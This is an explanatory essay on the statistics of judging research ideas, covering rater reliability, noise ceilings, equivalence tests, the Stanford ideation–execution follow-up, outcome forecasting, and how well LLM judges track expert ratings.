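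If $n$ people rate an idea and their whims are independent, the average of their scores still contains all of $t$ and $b$. The whims partly cancel, and their variance falls from $\mathrm{var}(e)$ to $\mathrm{var}(e)/n$. Choose units so that one person's score has a variance of 1. A single rating's reliability $r$ is then the variance of $t + b$, and the remaining $1 - r$ is whim. The reliability of the average is its shared variance divided by its total variance:

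$$R_n = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/n} = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of $n$ people. A single-rater reliability of 0.25, about what the Stanford novelty scores had, rises to 0.40 with two raters, 0.57 with four and 0.77 with ten.

The first few raters add the most reliability. A study would need 12 raters per idea to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 27 to reach 0.90. At the Stanford rate of $25 a review, 12 raters would cost $300 per idea, a ninth of what it cost to have an idea carried out.

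Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, applied the formula to the same 98 Stanford proposals to get a human standard for the LLM judges they were using to score ideas. They repeatedly split each proposal's reviewers into halves, and the correlation between the halves' novelty scores averaged 0.262. A full panel is twice the size of a half, so they set $n$ to 2 and got 0.415 for the full panel. Two-thirds of the proposals had only two reviewers, so each half was usually one person, and 0.262 is close to the alpha that Liu and colleagues found.

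The 95% interval around 0.415 runs from 0.113 to 0.605, so the full panel's reliability could be anywhere from poor to fairly respectable. For feasibility, the halves correlated at only 0.123, which the formula raises to 0.219, with an interval that includes zero. Yu and colleagues also caution that the formula is only approximate here, because some proposals had an odd number of reviewers, which makes the halves unequal, and because the study used rank correlations, while the formula is meant for Pearson correlations.

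### The noise ceiling

Noise also hides the connection between ratings and other things. Suppose that researchers want to know how closely ratings $x$ track some other measure $y$, and that both are noisy. The noise makes each measure vary more but does nothing to make them vary together, so the observed correlation is weaker than the real one:

$$r_{xy} = \rho\,\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

In this attenuation formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two quantities without noise, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If idea ratings and the scores of finished projects both had a reliability of 0.40, a perfect relationship between them would appear as a correlation of only 0.40. A weak correlation between two noisy measures is therefore weaker evidence against a relationship than it seems.

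The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with the ratings that any predictor can reach, except by luck. A judge reaches it by predicting exactly the part of the scores that raters share, with no noise of its own. Then $\rho$ and the judge's reliability are both 1, and its correlation with the ratings is $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the reliability of the ratings.

An automated method can agree with an expert more than experts agree with each other. Noise in both experts' scores lowers the correlation between them, but a perfect judge would add no noise of its own. If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.25, a perfect judge's would have a correlation of 0.50 with either expert's, and about 0.66 with the average of the two or three reviewers that the Stanford proposals had. Liu and colleagues argue instead that a method can't be expected to exceed the agreement between experts, and they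 conclude that their own method's correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average novelty scores "approaches the practical upper bound". In their own comparison, the LLM GPT-5.2 reached 0.425, well above the alpha of about 0.25 that they take as the limit.

The 0.415 that Yu and colleagues calculated is how well a second panel of the same size would be expected to match the first. It isn't a ceiling either, since a perfect judge would score about 0.64. That ceiling is calculated from the reliability, so it is just as uncertain. Across Yu and colleagues' interval for the reliability, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.78, which makes it hard to know how much room a judge has for improvement.

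### Choosing one idea and comparing two groups

Suppose a laboratory wants to fund the best proposal in a pile, and two reviewers score each one for novelty. One proposal gets an average of 8, while the average for the whole pile is 5.24, as it was in the Stanford data. With a reliability of 0.40, only 40% of the lead is likely to survive a larger panel, so the best estimate of what many reviewers would say is

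$$5.24 + 0.40 \times (8 - 5.24) \approx 6.3$$

The more proposals there are, the more the top score depends on luck. Even with two proposals, picking the one with the higher average from two reviewers would match a very large panel's preference only about 72% of the time, and with ten reviewers about 84%.

Comparing groups is easier because errors also cancel across ideas. One overly harsh review of an AI proposal makes little difference to the average of 49, so the Stanford study could find a 0.76-point lead in novelty despite its noisy scores. In *Ideation Arena*, each system took part in between 434 and 643 comparisons. A single vote is almost no evidence of a system's win rate, but after 500 votes the standard error is about two percentage points, small enough to clearly distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%.

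Chen and colleagues recalculated the ranking from 200 random halves of the panel, and the results had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. That slightly overstates the stability, because the full ranking includes each half's votes. If the full ranking is roughly the average of two halves, the halves would have a correlation of about 0.92 with each other, which is still very high for a panel whose members agreed 56.8% of the time.

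The biology trial is a more extreme case, with only four experts making about 50 comparisons each. Their ratings still separated the strongest system, GPT-5.1 (1237.6), from the weakest, GPT-4o (742.1), and the 95% intervals were far apart. The four experts in the physics trial also separated those two, but the intervals for the agent AI-Researcher and the model it runs on overlapped. A small panel can be enough to detect large differences between systems but not small ones.

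Comparing groups and choosing an idea also call for different ways to allocate the same number of reviews. With 100 reviews per group and a single-rater reliability of 0.25, the standard error of a group's average is 0.10 of a single review's standard deviation if 100 ideas get one review each, and 0.18 if ten ideas get ten reviews each. To compare groups, researchers should therefore spread their reviews over as many ideas as possible, although with one review per idea they could not tell how much reviewers agree. To choose an idea, they should concentrate the reviews on a few candidates.

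This changes if ideas are expensive. Si and colleagues paid $300 for each human proposal, 12 times the cost of a review. To get the most precise average for the money, the number of reviews per idea should be about

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r} \times \frac{\text{cost of an idea}}{\text{cost of a review}}} = \sqrt{3 \times 12} = 6$$

Ideally, each human idea would have had about six reviews instead of two to four. AI ideas cost so little to generate that the money would be better spent on reviewing more of them once each.

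### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging reduces only the whim $e$. It doesn't reduce $b$, the bias that raters share, and the Spearman–Brown formula includes $b$ in the reliable score. The table below starts from a single-rater reliability of 0.25 and splits what raters share evenly between bias and quality. The even split is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

| Raters per idea | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling | Correlation with actual quality |
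|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

With enough raters, the reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with quality never gets above 0.71. Fifty raters would produce very consistent scores, but these would track quality only slightly better than ten raters' scores would. A judge that learned to copy the shared bias would get closer to the noise ceiling without getting any better at recognising good research.

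Length is a possible bias of this kind. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons between systems of similar strength, raters preferred the longer proposal for overall quality 55.8% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, though that figure comes from a different set of comparisons. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the ranking with a term for length, its rank correlation with the original was 0.84 for overall quality and 0.75 for specificity. This was a noticeable change, while dropping half the raters had hardly changed the ranking.

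It isn't clear which ranking is better. Longer proposals may deserve to win because they have room for the loss functions, comparisons and experimental plans that raters were told to look for. Chen and colleagues noticed that the proposals from low-ranking systems often read like abstracts, with no definite method. Adjusting for length could then remove some real differences in quality. But the raters could also have rewarded proposals for looking thorough. Adding more raters who think the same way would make either ranking more stable without showing which is right.

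Raters may also share a tendency to let one general impression affect their scores on every criterion. The systems' scores on the five criteria had correlations above 0.95, so a system that ranked high for novelty also ranked high for feasibility. In the Stanford study, novelty and feasibility had a correlation of −0.07 across individual reviews. A shared general impression would produce high correlations between systems, but stronger LLMs might also be better at everything, which would produce them even if raters considered each criterion separately.

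### When "no significant difference" means "equal"

Si and colleagues describe the program's own picks and the human ideas as comparable on everything except novelty, but acknowledge that their study was too small to determine whether the two groups differed in other ways.

On overall quality, the AI lead was 0.14 points. The two averages had standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17, so the standard error of the lead is

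$$\sqrt{0.19^2 + 0.17^2} \approx 0.255$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.36 to 0.64. It includes zero, but also differences that many people would care about. If the AI ideas had really been half a point better, a study this size would have found a significant difference only about half the time, and less often under the stricter threshold Si and colleagues used because they were testing several criteria. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not good evidence that there is no difference.

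An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The margin should be the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the real difference is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. With a margin of half a point, that takes two one-sided tests:

$$\frac{0.14 + 0.5}{0.255} \approx 2.51 \qquad \frac{0.5 - 0.14}{0.255} \approx 1.41$$

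Each test statistic has to be above about 1.66 to pass at the usual 5% level. The first, 2.51, rules out the AI ideas being half a point worse than the human ones. The second, 1.41, doesn't rule out their being half a point better, because its p-value is about 8%. That test would have passed with a margin of 0.6 points, which is why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results.

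A half-point margin may be too wide, even on a ten-point scale. By the rough estimate above, most of the variation in overall scores was noise, and the part that reviewers shared had a standard deviation of only about half a point. If so, a half-point margin would treat a typical idea and one clearly above average as equivalent. A quarter of a point might be more sensible.

That would take a much larger study. If there were truly no difference, a study would need about 110 ideas in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the test with a half-point margin, and about 430 with a quarter-point margin. Averaging more reviews per idea could reduce the number of ideas needed. If overall scores are as noisy as estimated, about seven reviews for each of the original 49 ideas would be enough for the half-point margin.

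The same problem affects the other criteria. For feasibility, the AI ideas averaged 0.23 points lower, with an interval from about 0.77 lower to 0.31 higher. That interval is compatible with equal feasibility, and also with a difference as large as the AI lead in novelty.

Yu and colleagues interpret a similar result more cautiously. Scores from one of their LLM judges correlated with the expert novelty ratings about as well as they estimate a second human panel's would. The two correlations differed by only 0.008, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.30 to 0.25. They state that this does not establish that the judge is equivalent to human reviewers.

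## Do the ratings predict how ideas turn out once carried out?

Adding reviewers makes a rating more reliable but doesn't show whether it predicts how an idea will turn out. Testing that requires carrying out the ideas and comparing the results with the ratings, as Si and colleagues did with 43 ideas from the 2024 Stanford study. The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas beforehand but scored lower once carried out, which is fairly solid evidence that the ratings were misleading. Within each group, the ratings were almost unrelated to how well the projects did, but this is weaker evidence because 43 ideas are too few to detect much.

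### How researchers carried out the ideas

Each researcher named their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues gave them a random idea on one of those topics without saying whether a person or an LLM had written it. This let researchers work in familiar areas without letting them pick the most promising ideas. In the end, 19 researchers finished projects based on human ideas and 24 finished ones based on AI ideas.

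The researchers could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They listed every change, and Si and colleagues checked the lists. One researcher found their idea too vague to carry out without inventing parts of the method, so Si and colleagues dropped that project from the study. The 43 who finished handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages.

One of the human ideas was a way to make an LLM act as though it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the LLM decides whether a question touches on the forbidden topic, a second answers ordinary questions, a third deflects forbidden ones, and a fourth checks the answer before the user sees it. The person who built it tested it on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, about what guessing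 would give, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. Reviewers gave the project an average overall score of 5.3 out of ten, the highest of the eight randomly chosen projects that Si and colleagues published in full, but below the 6 that marks the acceptance threshold of a major conference.

A new panel of 58 reviewers, drawn from a similar population to the first, read the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, and spent about 52 minutes on each. The form was close to the earlier one, with two main differences. Reviewers now rated effectiveness by how much the method had outperformed existing methods, instead of forecasting it. They also scored the soundness of the work, the quality of the code and how faithfully the project followed the original plan. Human and AI projects scored almost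 the same for faithfulness (6.48 and 6.42 out of ten) and identically for code quality (3.58 out of five), so careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain the results.

### The scores before and after

These are the average scores for the 43 ideas, with each idea counted once:

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
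| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The ideation–execution gap is an idea's score after it has been carried out minus its score as a proposal. For effectiveness, the gap averaged −1.88 points for the AI ideas and −0.05 for the human ideas. Once carried out, the average AI idea scored between 3 and 5 for effectiveness, where 3 meant that the method mostly just matched existing ones and 5 meant mixed results with small gains.

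The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points, though their other scores hardly moved. Part of that fall may come from a change of standard, because reviewers were now judging a short conference paper. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.98 points, about three times as much.

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four criteria. Comparing each idea's score with its own earlier score removes much of the variation in quality between ideas, so it can detect a difference that a comparison of final scores would miss.

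The final scores give a less clear result. Human ideas scored higher on every criterion, including soundness, but none of the differences was significant when each project counted once. The lead was significant on everything but novelty when Si and colleagues treated the 181 reviews as independent, but reviews of the same project are not independent. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that final scores would differ between human and AI ideas, and they acknowledge that they had too few projects to confirm it.

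Before execution, the AI ideas led the human ideas by 1.17 points on effectiveness. Afterwards, they trailed by 0.66 points. The p-value implies a standard error of about half a point, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 points behind to 0.4 points ahead. The human ideas may not have been better, but an AI lead as large as the ratings predicted is very unlikely.

### Did the ideas with better ratings do better?

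A rating could be wrong about AI ideas as a group and still pick out the best ideas within each group. Si and colleagues checked this by calculating the correlation between the scores before and after execution, separately for the AI and human ideas. The 95% intervals in this table are calculated from their correlations and the number of ideas:

| Criterion | AI ideas (24) | 95% interval | Human ideas (19) | 95% interval |
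|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.42 to 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.52 to 0.38 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | −0.64 to 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.27 to 0.60 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.54 | 0.02 | −0.44 to 0.47 |
| Overall | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.32 to 0.57 |

Correlations can't go beyond 1 or −1, so their errors are lopsided. The usual remedy is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the errors roughly follow a bell curve with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ ideas. For the AI ideas' overall scores, that gives

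$$\operatorname{artanh}(-0.09) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{24-3}} \approx -0.09 \pm 0.43$$

Converting the two ends back gives an interval from −0.48 to 0.33. At the top of that range, the ratings would account for about 11% of the variation in project outcomes. The study therefore rules out that the overall ratings strongly predicted outcomes for the AI ideas, but they could still have been modestly useful. For the human ideas, even a correlation of 0.5 is possible. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33.

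The correlation for excitement was −0.32, which would mean that the more exciting an AI proposal sounded, the less exciting the finished project tended to be. But it isn't statistically significant, and one correlation of that size among eight could easily be chance.

Noise in the scores makes the evidence weaker still. By the estimate in the previous section, one reviewer's overall score for a proposal had a reliability of only about 0.1, which makes the average of two to four reviewers about 0.2. The finished projects had more reviewers, and the spread of their averages suggests a reliability of very roughly 0.5. Suppose that what reviewers collectively thought of a proposal predicted perfectly what reviewers would collectively think of the project. The attenuation formula says that the observed correlation would then be only

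$$\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

That is just inside the interval for the AI ideas and well inside the one for the human ideas. Even with this perfect relationship, a study of 24 ideas would find a significant correlation only about a third of the time. A study would need about 75 ideas to find a significant correlation 80% of the time.

A laboratory choosing between proposals usually has noisy scores from two or three reviewers, and here such scores had no visible connection with the outcome. The correlations are therefore more of a problem for ratings as people actually use them, but they don't show that the opinion of a large panel would be useless.

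### Why the AI ideas fell further

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments into ten categories, such as novelty, experiment design and empirical performance, and compared the comments on the proposals with those on the finished projects. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the outcome was hard to predict. Almost all reviewers of the finished projects took the results into account. One marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it was hardly better than prompting the LLM to be empathetic.

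The weight reviewers gave to effectiveness hardly changed. The correlation between effectiveness and overall scores was 0.64 for the proposals, when reviewers had to predict effectiveness, and 0.65 for the finished projects. Reviewers seem to have cared about results all along but been too optimistic about them.

Reviewers of the proposals also paid little attention to experimental design. They rarely mentioned missing comparisons, unsuitable measures or computing costs, which came up often in reviews of the finished work. One AI idea, "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation", used different measures from earlier research, so readers could not compare its results with anyone else's. According to Si and colleagues, no reviewer had noticed this in the proposal.

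These explanations apply to any proposal, but the human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so something must have made reviewers more optimistic about the AI ideas in particular. The first panel had noticed that the human ideas were closer to existing research. Reviewers may have been able to guess the results of those ideas from similar methods, while the less familiar AI ideas left more room for optimism. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation.

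Some AI proposals were also attractive because they promised work that was too expensive to carry out. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed hiring native speakers and cultural experts to judge an LLM's answers, an analysis that a reviewer of the proposal called a potential major contribution. The person carrying it out used an LLM as the judge to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had really improved. The same thing happened to six of the 24 AI ideas and to none of the human ones.

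This explains little of the drop. When Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' average drop in effectiveness score grew from 1.88 to 1.92 points, so the six must have dropped by about 1.75 points, slightly less than the rest. The six also dropped less on excitement, by about 1.5 points compared with 1.8 for the other 18, although losing a study with native speakers should have hurt that score most.

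Besides the changes to human evaluation, the researchers made 18 dataset changes to the 24 AI ideas and 11 to the 19 human ideas. They also changed measures 13 times for the AI ideas and five times for the human ideas. One AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist. Most of these changes were probably improvements, since the researchers were choosing better tests, but they suggest that the AI plans were less well thought out in ways the first reviewers had missed.

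### Weak points in the comparison

Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while Si and colleagues' earlier study reported averages of 5.48 for the AI ideas picked by the program and 5.57 for those picked by hand. The human ideas in the follow-up had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. The ratings were noisy, so some of the AI ideas' extra points were probably luck and would have disappeared in a second round of scoring even if nobody had carried out the ideas.

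At most, luck accounts for roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two gaps on effectiveness, the amount expected if both groups were really only average for their sets. That would leave about one point, which is close to the edge of statistical significance. The result for excitement is safer, because the same calculation removes at most about 0.6 of its 1.84 points.

Si and colleagues don't say which set the AI ideas came from, only that an LLM agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced them. The ideas' average scores for novelty (5.78) and overall quality (5.38) are closer to those of the hand-picked set (5.78 and 5.32) than to those of the program's own picks (5.62 and 4.83). This suggests that they were hand-picked, but the 24 ideas could also be a lucky sample or a mixture, and their effectiveness score matches neither set. If they were hand-picked, a human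 expert had already selected the ideas that lost their lead.

Twenty-three people also dropped out. One left because the idea was too vague, and the others gave personal reasons. People may be more likely to give a personal reason when a project is going badly, which would leave the more promising ideas in the study. This could have helped either group. People who finished a human idea spent about 20% longer on it than those who finished an AI idea (113 hours compared with 94), although they were less familiar with their topics. The extra time could have improved their results, or they may have kept working because their ideas were going well.

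A more basic problem is that the scores after execution are expert ratings too. Carrying out an idea doesn't make it any less new, yet the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by more than a point while those of the human ideas stayed the same. The reviewers who scored the ideas after execution had more time and a later cutoff for existing work (anything published before December 2024), so they may have recognised some of the copied methods that Gupta and Pruthi found in similar AI proposals. But disappointing results can also make an idea seem less original. Changes in novelty and overall scores had a correlation of 0.81, which would fit one general impression affecting both.

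Effectiveness is the criterion least open to this objection, because reviewers could judge it from the results. According to a summary of the version presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Si and colleagues found that reviewers agreed 84.3% of the time on effectiveness, apparently by the same measure that gave 56.1% for the proposals. The published scores are consistent with that figure. Individual reviews of effectiveness had a standard deviation of about 2.0, and the p-value implies about 1.6 for the project averages. If reviewers had agreed no more than chance, the averages would have had a standard deviation of only about 1.0. Reviewers of finished work seem to have detected real differences between projects, although a project can be effective without being important.

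### Choosing the better of two ideas

A study can avoid rating outcomes by comparing how two methods scored on the same tests. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had been compared in a single published paper, and had an LLM describe each method without its results. Each pair had been compared on at least three tests, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. Forecasters had to predict which method had won.

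Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts to judge 45 difficult pairs of research ideas from five areas of language-processing research. Five experts judged each pair, and most had published on the topic. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). The 95% interval is about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill, but they were not reliably better than chance.

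Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure, 60.0%, for the best expert on each topic, but they chose that expert by performance on the same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently at random would be right about 69% of the time on average. The 60% is therefore not evidence that any of the experts could predict results.

On average, an expert's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement on conference decisions. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which inflates the figure. If five people guessed at random, each would match the majority whenever at least two of the other four agreed with them, which happens 11 times in 16, or 69% of the time. The experts agreed only a little more than that, and the majority's answer was no guide to the correct one.

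An LLM did better after training. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a program that searched for and summarised relevant papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. At least one method in every test pair had appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not simply have remembered the results. It got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did, but with so few pairs that lead is not secure.

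The scoring was also stricter for LLMs than for people. Wen and colleagues asked the models about each pair twice, with the methods in a different order, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, while one with consistent but uninformative preferences would score 50%. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing, but the model could also have had some skill and been inconsistent. The experts saw each pair only once, so the rule makes the trained model's lead more impressive.

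Wen and colleagues tested whether the model relied on superficial features of the descriptions. They had an LLM suggest hundreds of features that might separate the methods the model preferred from the others, such as being more specialised, and kept 289 of them. The model was right 81.3% of the time when the winning method had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less, so it relied on these features to some extent but was usually right even when they favoured the losing method. Mathematically complex methods that turned out not to work often misled the experts.

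The model's forecasts for the Stanford projects are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues paired each finished idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on, and the model picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). The interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Because every pair set a new idea against an older method, either always picking the new idea or always picking the older method would also beat 50%, unless exactly half of the new ideas won. Without knowing how many won, we can't tell whether the model did better than that simple rule.

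Predicting which method scores higher is a narrower task than judging a research idea, because a method can win on every test even if people learn little from it. The methods also came from published papers, which include few of the weakest ideas, so choosing between them may be harder than choosing between raw proposals. The two studies share an author, Si, so they are not fully independent, but their results are consistent. The Stanford reviewers overestimated the effectiveness of AI ideas, and the experts in this study could not tell which published method had worked better.

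*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a larger project, took its winning and losing ideas from public leaderboards. Smaller models trained on these comparisons matched or beat the leading general-purpose LLMs at predicting the winners. The work covers only language processing, and it does not yet include enough experiments to show how much such a model would help researchers choose ideas.

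### Other fields and newer models

All 43 of the Stanford ideas were about prompting, and Si and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other sciences or to research that requires training large models or collecting a lot of data. Experts might predict results better in a field with well-tested theory than in prompting, where a method often works or fails for reasons nobody understands. The outcomes were also short-term, since reviewers judged a short paper and not what other researchers later did with it.

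The AI ideas came from a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the study with a newer model. Better models may shrink the gap by proposing methods that work more often, or widen it by writing more convincing proposals.

The closest recent evidence is a much smaller comparison by Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. They collected 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and a judge with access to related papers made the same kind of choice. Li and Chen argue that a written idea leaves out the experiments and reasoning that shaped it, so a reader can't tell a tested idea from a plausible one. Nobody carried out the rewrites, though, so some of the ten could have been improvements.

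## Does matching expert ratings make an automated judge sound?

An automated judge that reproduces expert ratings has learned what experts tend to like, and it repeats the mistakes they share. Researchers have still put a lot of work into these judges because they can score thousands of ideas, more than any panel has time to read. The best judges now agree with expert preferences much more often than chance, but that doesn't show that they can identify ideas that will succeed.

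### How researchers build and test a judge

The simplest way to build an LLM judge is to give an LLM the review form and ask for a score. This can produce high scores that don't distinguish well between proposals. In an example from Liu and colleagues, experts rated two Stanford proposals 5.50 and 5.67 out of ten for novelty, while Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models gave both proposals an 8.

Another way is to have the LLM choose between two ideas. Si and colleagues did this in their tournament because LLMs had been poor at predicting conference scores directly. They used the Swiss system, common in chess, in which an idea gets a point for each win and is next compared with an idea that has a similar number of points. Ranking 200 ideas over five rounds takes 500 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 19,900.

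Developers can also train a model on past reviews to predict reviewers' scores or decisions. This fits the model to reviewers' habits, good and bad, much more closely than the method Si and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues instead trained their forecaster on experimental results, so it was less likely to copy reviewers.

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with expert ratings. They report either how often the judge makes the same choice as the experts or how closely its scores correlate with theirs.

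### What the agreement figures measure

The 2024 Stanford study tested five judges on the quarter of ideas with the highest average review scores and the quarter with the lowest. A judge was right if it scored a top-quarter idea above its own median score or a bottom-quarter idea below it. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing pairs of ideas, was right 53.3% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. The worst, the reviewer program from The AI Scientist, was right 43.3% of the time. All five results are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that the test used 60 ideas and that the best judge got 32 right and the worst 26. The 95% interval for the best judge would then run from about 41% to 65%, so the test could not distinguish a judge no better than chance from a fairly good one.

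In 2026, Chen and colleagues turned the votes from their arena into a much larger test, Ideation Arena Eval. The judge reads two proposals that experts have compared and picks the better one or calls a tie. Its score, called soft accuracy, gives full credit for matching the experts' choice and half credit whenever the experts called a tie. On overall quality, guessing would score 50.57%. The best of 14 LLMs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 72.56%, and most of the others scored in the low to mid 60s.

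The tests behind the 53.3% and 72.56% scores are too different for the rise to be read as two years of progress. GPT-4o scored 50.0% in the Stanford study when it rated ideas directly and 45.0% when it compared pairs, but 59.52% on Ideation Arena Eval. The Stanford figures are very uncertain, but part of the rise probably comes from the difference between the tests.

The newer test is easier in one important way, because a judge can often pick the winner by recognising which proposal came from the stronger system. The arena's proposals came from 24 systems of very different strength, while the Stanford ideas were all about prompting and followed one template. Going by the Elo ratings, a rule that always chose the higher-ranked system would match roughly 73% of the votes on overall quality, about the same as the best judge's 72.56%. Nobody could have used this rule in advance, because the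 rankings come from the same votes. But it shows that a judge could score that well without being able to tell one system's good ideas from its bad ones.

All 14 judges did worst on feasibility, where the best score was 64.56% and only three scored above 60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that LLMs have trouble spotting ideas that look plausible but have weak methods. This may be true, but the raters also agreed with each other slightly less often on feasibility than on overall quality. A judge that always chose the higher-ranked system would score only about 67% on feasibility, so most of the best judge's eight-point drop could come from the raters' votes rather than from a weakness in the judge.

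The human agreement rate is not a fair comparison either. Two raters agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, far less often than the best judge seems to agree with experts. A judge with no noise of its own can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, but under the bell-curve formula for preferences, a 56.8% agreement rate would limit even a perfect judge to matching a single vote about 65% of the time. The best judge's score over 6,000 pairs is too far above that limit to be luck. More likely, 56.8% understates how much the raters agreed across the whole set. The spread of Elo ratings implies that two raters would agree on at least 64% of randomly chosen pairs, and the pairs that more than one person judged may have been unusually hard.

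The ranking of the judges is also unsettled. Chen and colleagues reran 11 of them on 500 comparisons to see whether swapping the order of the two proposals changed the verdict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the 11 on the full set, came seventh in the rerun. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was not in the rerun because the version they had used was no longer available.

### Is a correlation of 0.37 close to the maximum?

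Correlations between judges and experts often look weak. Their defenders argue that experts disagree so much that no judge could do much better. Liu and colleagues make this argument for an automated measure of novelty. Their program breaks an idea into parts, such as the problem, the method and the expected contribution, and searches 259,340 AI papers for the closest match to each part. The novelty score is

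$$N = 1 - \frac{\sum_v w_v s_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

where $s_v$ is the similarity between part $v$ and its closest match, and $w_v$ is larger for parts that are more central to the idea's argument. An idea scores high if its main parts resemble nothing in the database.

On 93 of the Stanford proposals, the program's scores correlated at 0.37 with the experts' average novelty scores. Llama 3 70B did equally well (0.371) when simply asked to rate the ideas. Liu and colleagues conclude that 0.37 is near the limit, because the experts' agreement with one another on these proposals was only about 0.25.

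They are right that noisy ratings can make a decent judge look poor. But their limit is too low, because the noise ceiling for these averages is about 0.66. Dividing by that ceiling estimates how closely the program would track the average of a very large panel:

$$\frac{0.37}{0.66} \approx 0.56$$

With only 93 ideas, the 95% interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.18 to 0.53, which puts the corrected figure between 0.27 and 0.81. The program could be a mediocre judge of what experts think or quite a good one. The noise ceiling is a reason to collect more ratings before dismissing a weakly correlated judge, but it isn't evidence that the judge is good.

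### A consistent judge can share the experts' mistakes

Even a judge that reached the ceiling would only reproduce the opinions that experts share. A more consistent judge may still rely on misleading cues, a risk that Si and colleagues call "trading variance for bias".

The trailer model shows how far this could go. Suppose that half of what reviewers share is quality and half is bias, as in the earlier table. Now take a judge that measures the bias perfectly and knows nothing about quality. Its correlation with the average ratings would be

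$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.66^2} \approx 0.47$$

This is higher than the 0.37 of Liu and colleagues' program and the 0.425 of GPT-5.2, the best LLM in their comparison. The even split is only an illustration, but we can't tell from the correlation alone whether a judge has learned the quality or the bias.

One of the program's failures shows how such an error could go unnoticed. A proposal for answering questions when sources conflict used "probabilistic opinion pooling", a version of an old statistical technique usually known by a slightly different name. The program didn't find the earlier work and scored the proposal 9.79 for novelty. The experts gave it 5.67 because they recognised the technique. If they had missed it too, as reviewers apparently missed some of the copied methods that Gupta and Pruthi found, the program's mistaken score would have counted as agreement with the experts.

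Scoring a judge by its agreement with human raters can also penalise it for avoiding a bias. When Chen and colleagues looked at pairs from systems of similar strength, human raters preferred the longer proposal on feasibility 56.5% of the time, and the LLM judges 50.9% of the time. If longer proposals only seem more feasible, the judges were right to ignore length, but doing so lowered their agreement scores. On overall quality, the judges favoured longer proposals slightly more than people did (58.9% against 55.8%).

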